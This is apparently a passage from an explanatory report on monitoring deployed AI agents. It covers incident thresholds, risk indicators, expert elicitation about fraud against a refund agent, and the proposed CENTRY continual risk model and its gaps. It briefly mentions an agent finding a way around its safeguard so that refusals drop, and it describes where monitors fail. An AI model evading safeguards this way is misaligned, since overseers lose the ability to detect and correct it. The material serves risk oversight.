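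A threshold also needs a margin for what the firm doesn't know. Suppose the firm will tolerate at most 25 real incidents in 25,000 runs. If it detects 60% of incidents, it would have found 15 by the time it reached that limit. If it detects only 39%, which its staged tests can't rule out, it would have found about ten. A threshold of ten allows for the lower detection rate, and the 12 incidents detected in October cross it. False alarms would be rare, because an unchanged agent that averages five detected incidents a month would reach ten in only about 3% of months. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers of the most advanced models often leave out such margins, although the EU's code of practice calls for them. Under the code, the margin should allow for changes after the assessment, weaknesses in the assessment itself and safeguards that turn out not to work.

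An indicator is useful only if it changes when the risk does. For example, the number of actions a safeguard refuses could fall because the agent behaves better or because it has found a way around the safeguard. After each incident, the investigator should check whether any indicator changed beforehand, and the firm should replace indicators that never change before incidents. The firm also shouldn't reward an owner for a low number of refusals, because the easiest way to reduce refusals is to loosen the safeguard.

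### Expert judgement for risks without data

Some risks have caused no incidents and have no good indicator. For example, fraudsters might discover a wording that makes the refund agent pay for goods nobody returned, then share it online. As with the hidden trigger in the risk register, the firm can learn little from its own records about how likely this is.

The remaining option is to ask people who know the subject, in a way that limits the usual errors. The question has to be precise, for example "What is the chance that such a trick will cost us more than €50,000 in the next 12 months?" Each person first answers alone, giving a range and reasons, so that nobody just follows the most senior colleague. They then read one another's reasons without names, discuss them and answer again.

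Suppose five people's final estimates are 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%. The median is 5%, but the register should contain all five answers and the reasons for them. The person who said 30% may have worked in fraud prevention and know something the others don't. Six months later, the firm asks the same people the same question about the next 12 months. If the median has doubled because two of them have seen such tricks on discussion forums, the group judges that the risk is growing, and the owner can look at the forums to check.

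It can help to divide a scenario into steps, such as somebody finding the wording, the trick spreading, and the refund limit failing to stop it. Ziosi and colleagues describe recent research that estimates each step separately and then combines the results. Researchers have applied this approach to nine models of cyberattack risk. Each step has to be estimated as if the earlier steps had happened, or the combined figure will be wrong.

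This is still judgement, and a single year without fraud would not show that 5% was right. The firm can partly test its experts by asking them for ranges on things it will soon know, such as next month's refusals, and checking how often the ranges contain the answer. Experts who do well on refusals may still estimate rare fraud poorly. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that the proper use and limits of expert judgement for advanced AI remain underexplored.

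### CENTRY, a proposed model for continual risk estimates

The methods so far produce a new estimate every few weeks. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a statistical model that would update its estimates after every action an AI system takes, and adjust the system when the estimates get too high.

CENTRY uses what the monitored system receives, what it does in response, and any restrictions CENTRY has already imposed, so it needs no access to the system's internals. Before it starts, people supply initial risk ratings for the system's data, hardware and model, along with a limit for each. They can train CENTRY on past cases in which investigators established why a system behaved as it did.

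The model then repeats a cycle. It predicts the system's next interaction and measures how surprising the actual interaction was as −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability it had assigned to that interaction. Next, it estimates three hidden quantities, which represent the risks from the data, the hardware and the model. If any resulting rating exceeds its limit, CENTRY selects a restriction, such as switching off a data source or requiring human approval. Finally, it updates itself.

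Banerjee and Raju illustrate this with an invented assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medicines. CENTRY assigns a 96% probability to a cautious answer, but the assistant confidently replies, without citing a source, that two drugs need no special monitoring when taken together. The surprise is −log(0.04), or 3.2, which exceeds the threshold of 2.5, so CENTRY flags the answer for investigation. It calculates a data risk of 0.977, above the limit of 0.3, and hardware and model risks of 0.011 and 0.036. CENTRY therefore disables an unreliable source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may give a confident answer.

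In this example, the rating of 0.977 is the estimated probability that a hidden number is above zero, not the probability of harm. Only evidence from real outcomes could connect that hidden number to harm. Banerjee and Raju stress that surprise doesn't measure risk either, since unusual answers may be harmless and harmful ones may be routine. They chose the hidden values by hand, so the example doesn't show that CENTRY could have inferred from the conversation that the data was at fault.

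Nobody has yet tested CENTRY on a real system. Banerjee and Raju offer mathematical proofs, and state that each holds only under its own assumptions. Some of these assumptions are hard to meet. For example, one proof guarantees, with a chosen probability, that all three risks will stay within their limits for a given number of time steps, but only if CENTRY's estimates of the chance of exceeding a limit are nearly correct. A 95% guarantee over 100 time steps leaves a 5% chance of failure. Divided equally among the three risks and the 100 steps, that allows each risk at most a one in 6,000 chance of exceeding its limit at any step. By the rule for clean runs, the firm would need about 18,000 observations without a single excess to confirm a chance that low, and it can't observe these risks directly.

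Another proof gives an upper bound on how long CENTRY takes to detect a lasting change in risk. It assumes that CENTRY is given the size of the change in advance and uses the correct value from the moment the change happens. The bound is therefore of little use for an unannounced model update, because the deployer doesn't know what changed.

CENTRY's three sources of risk also leave out much of what goes wrong with agents. CENTRY has no separate ratings for tools, permissions, human approval or contact with other agents. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge this and suggest adding such sources later. As it stands, CENTRY might detect that the refund agent's runs had become longer, but it could attribute any added risk only to data, hardware or the model, even if the cause was a new payment tool.

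Banerjee and Raju also mention less ambitious methods that only raise an alarm. In one, by Zhang and colleagues, people check a small sample of a system's results and software labels the rest. The method combines the checks and the labels to calculate a level that the error rate has probably exceeded. It limits false alarms no matter how often someone looks at the figures, which would help a firm that checks its incident rate every day.

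Before using CENTRY for decisions, a deployer could try one of the tests that Banerjee and Raju propose. Testers worsen one part of a system and keep the rest as constant as possible. If they worsen the data, for example, the data rating should rise and the other two should stay about the same. The trading firm could test any monitoring product the same way in a closed copy of its systems, by giving the refund agent an out-of-date price list and checking whether an alarm goes off and identifies the right cause.
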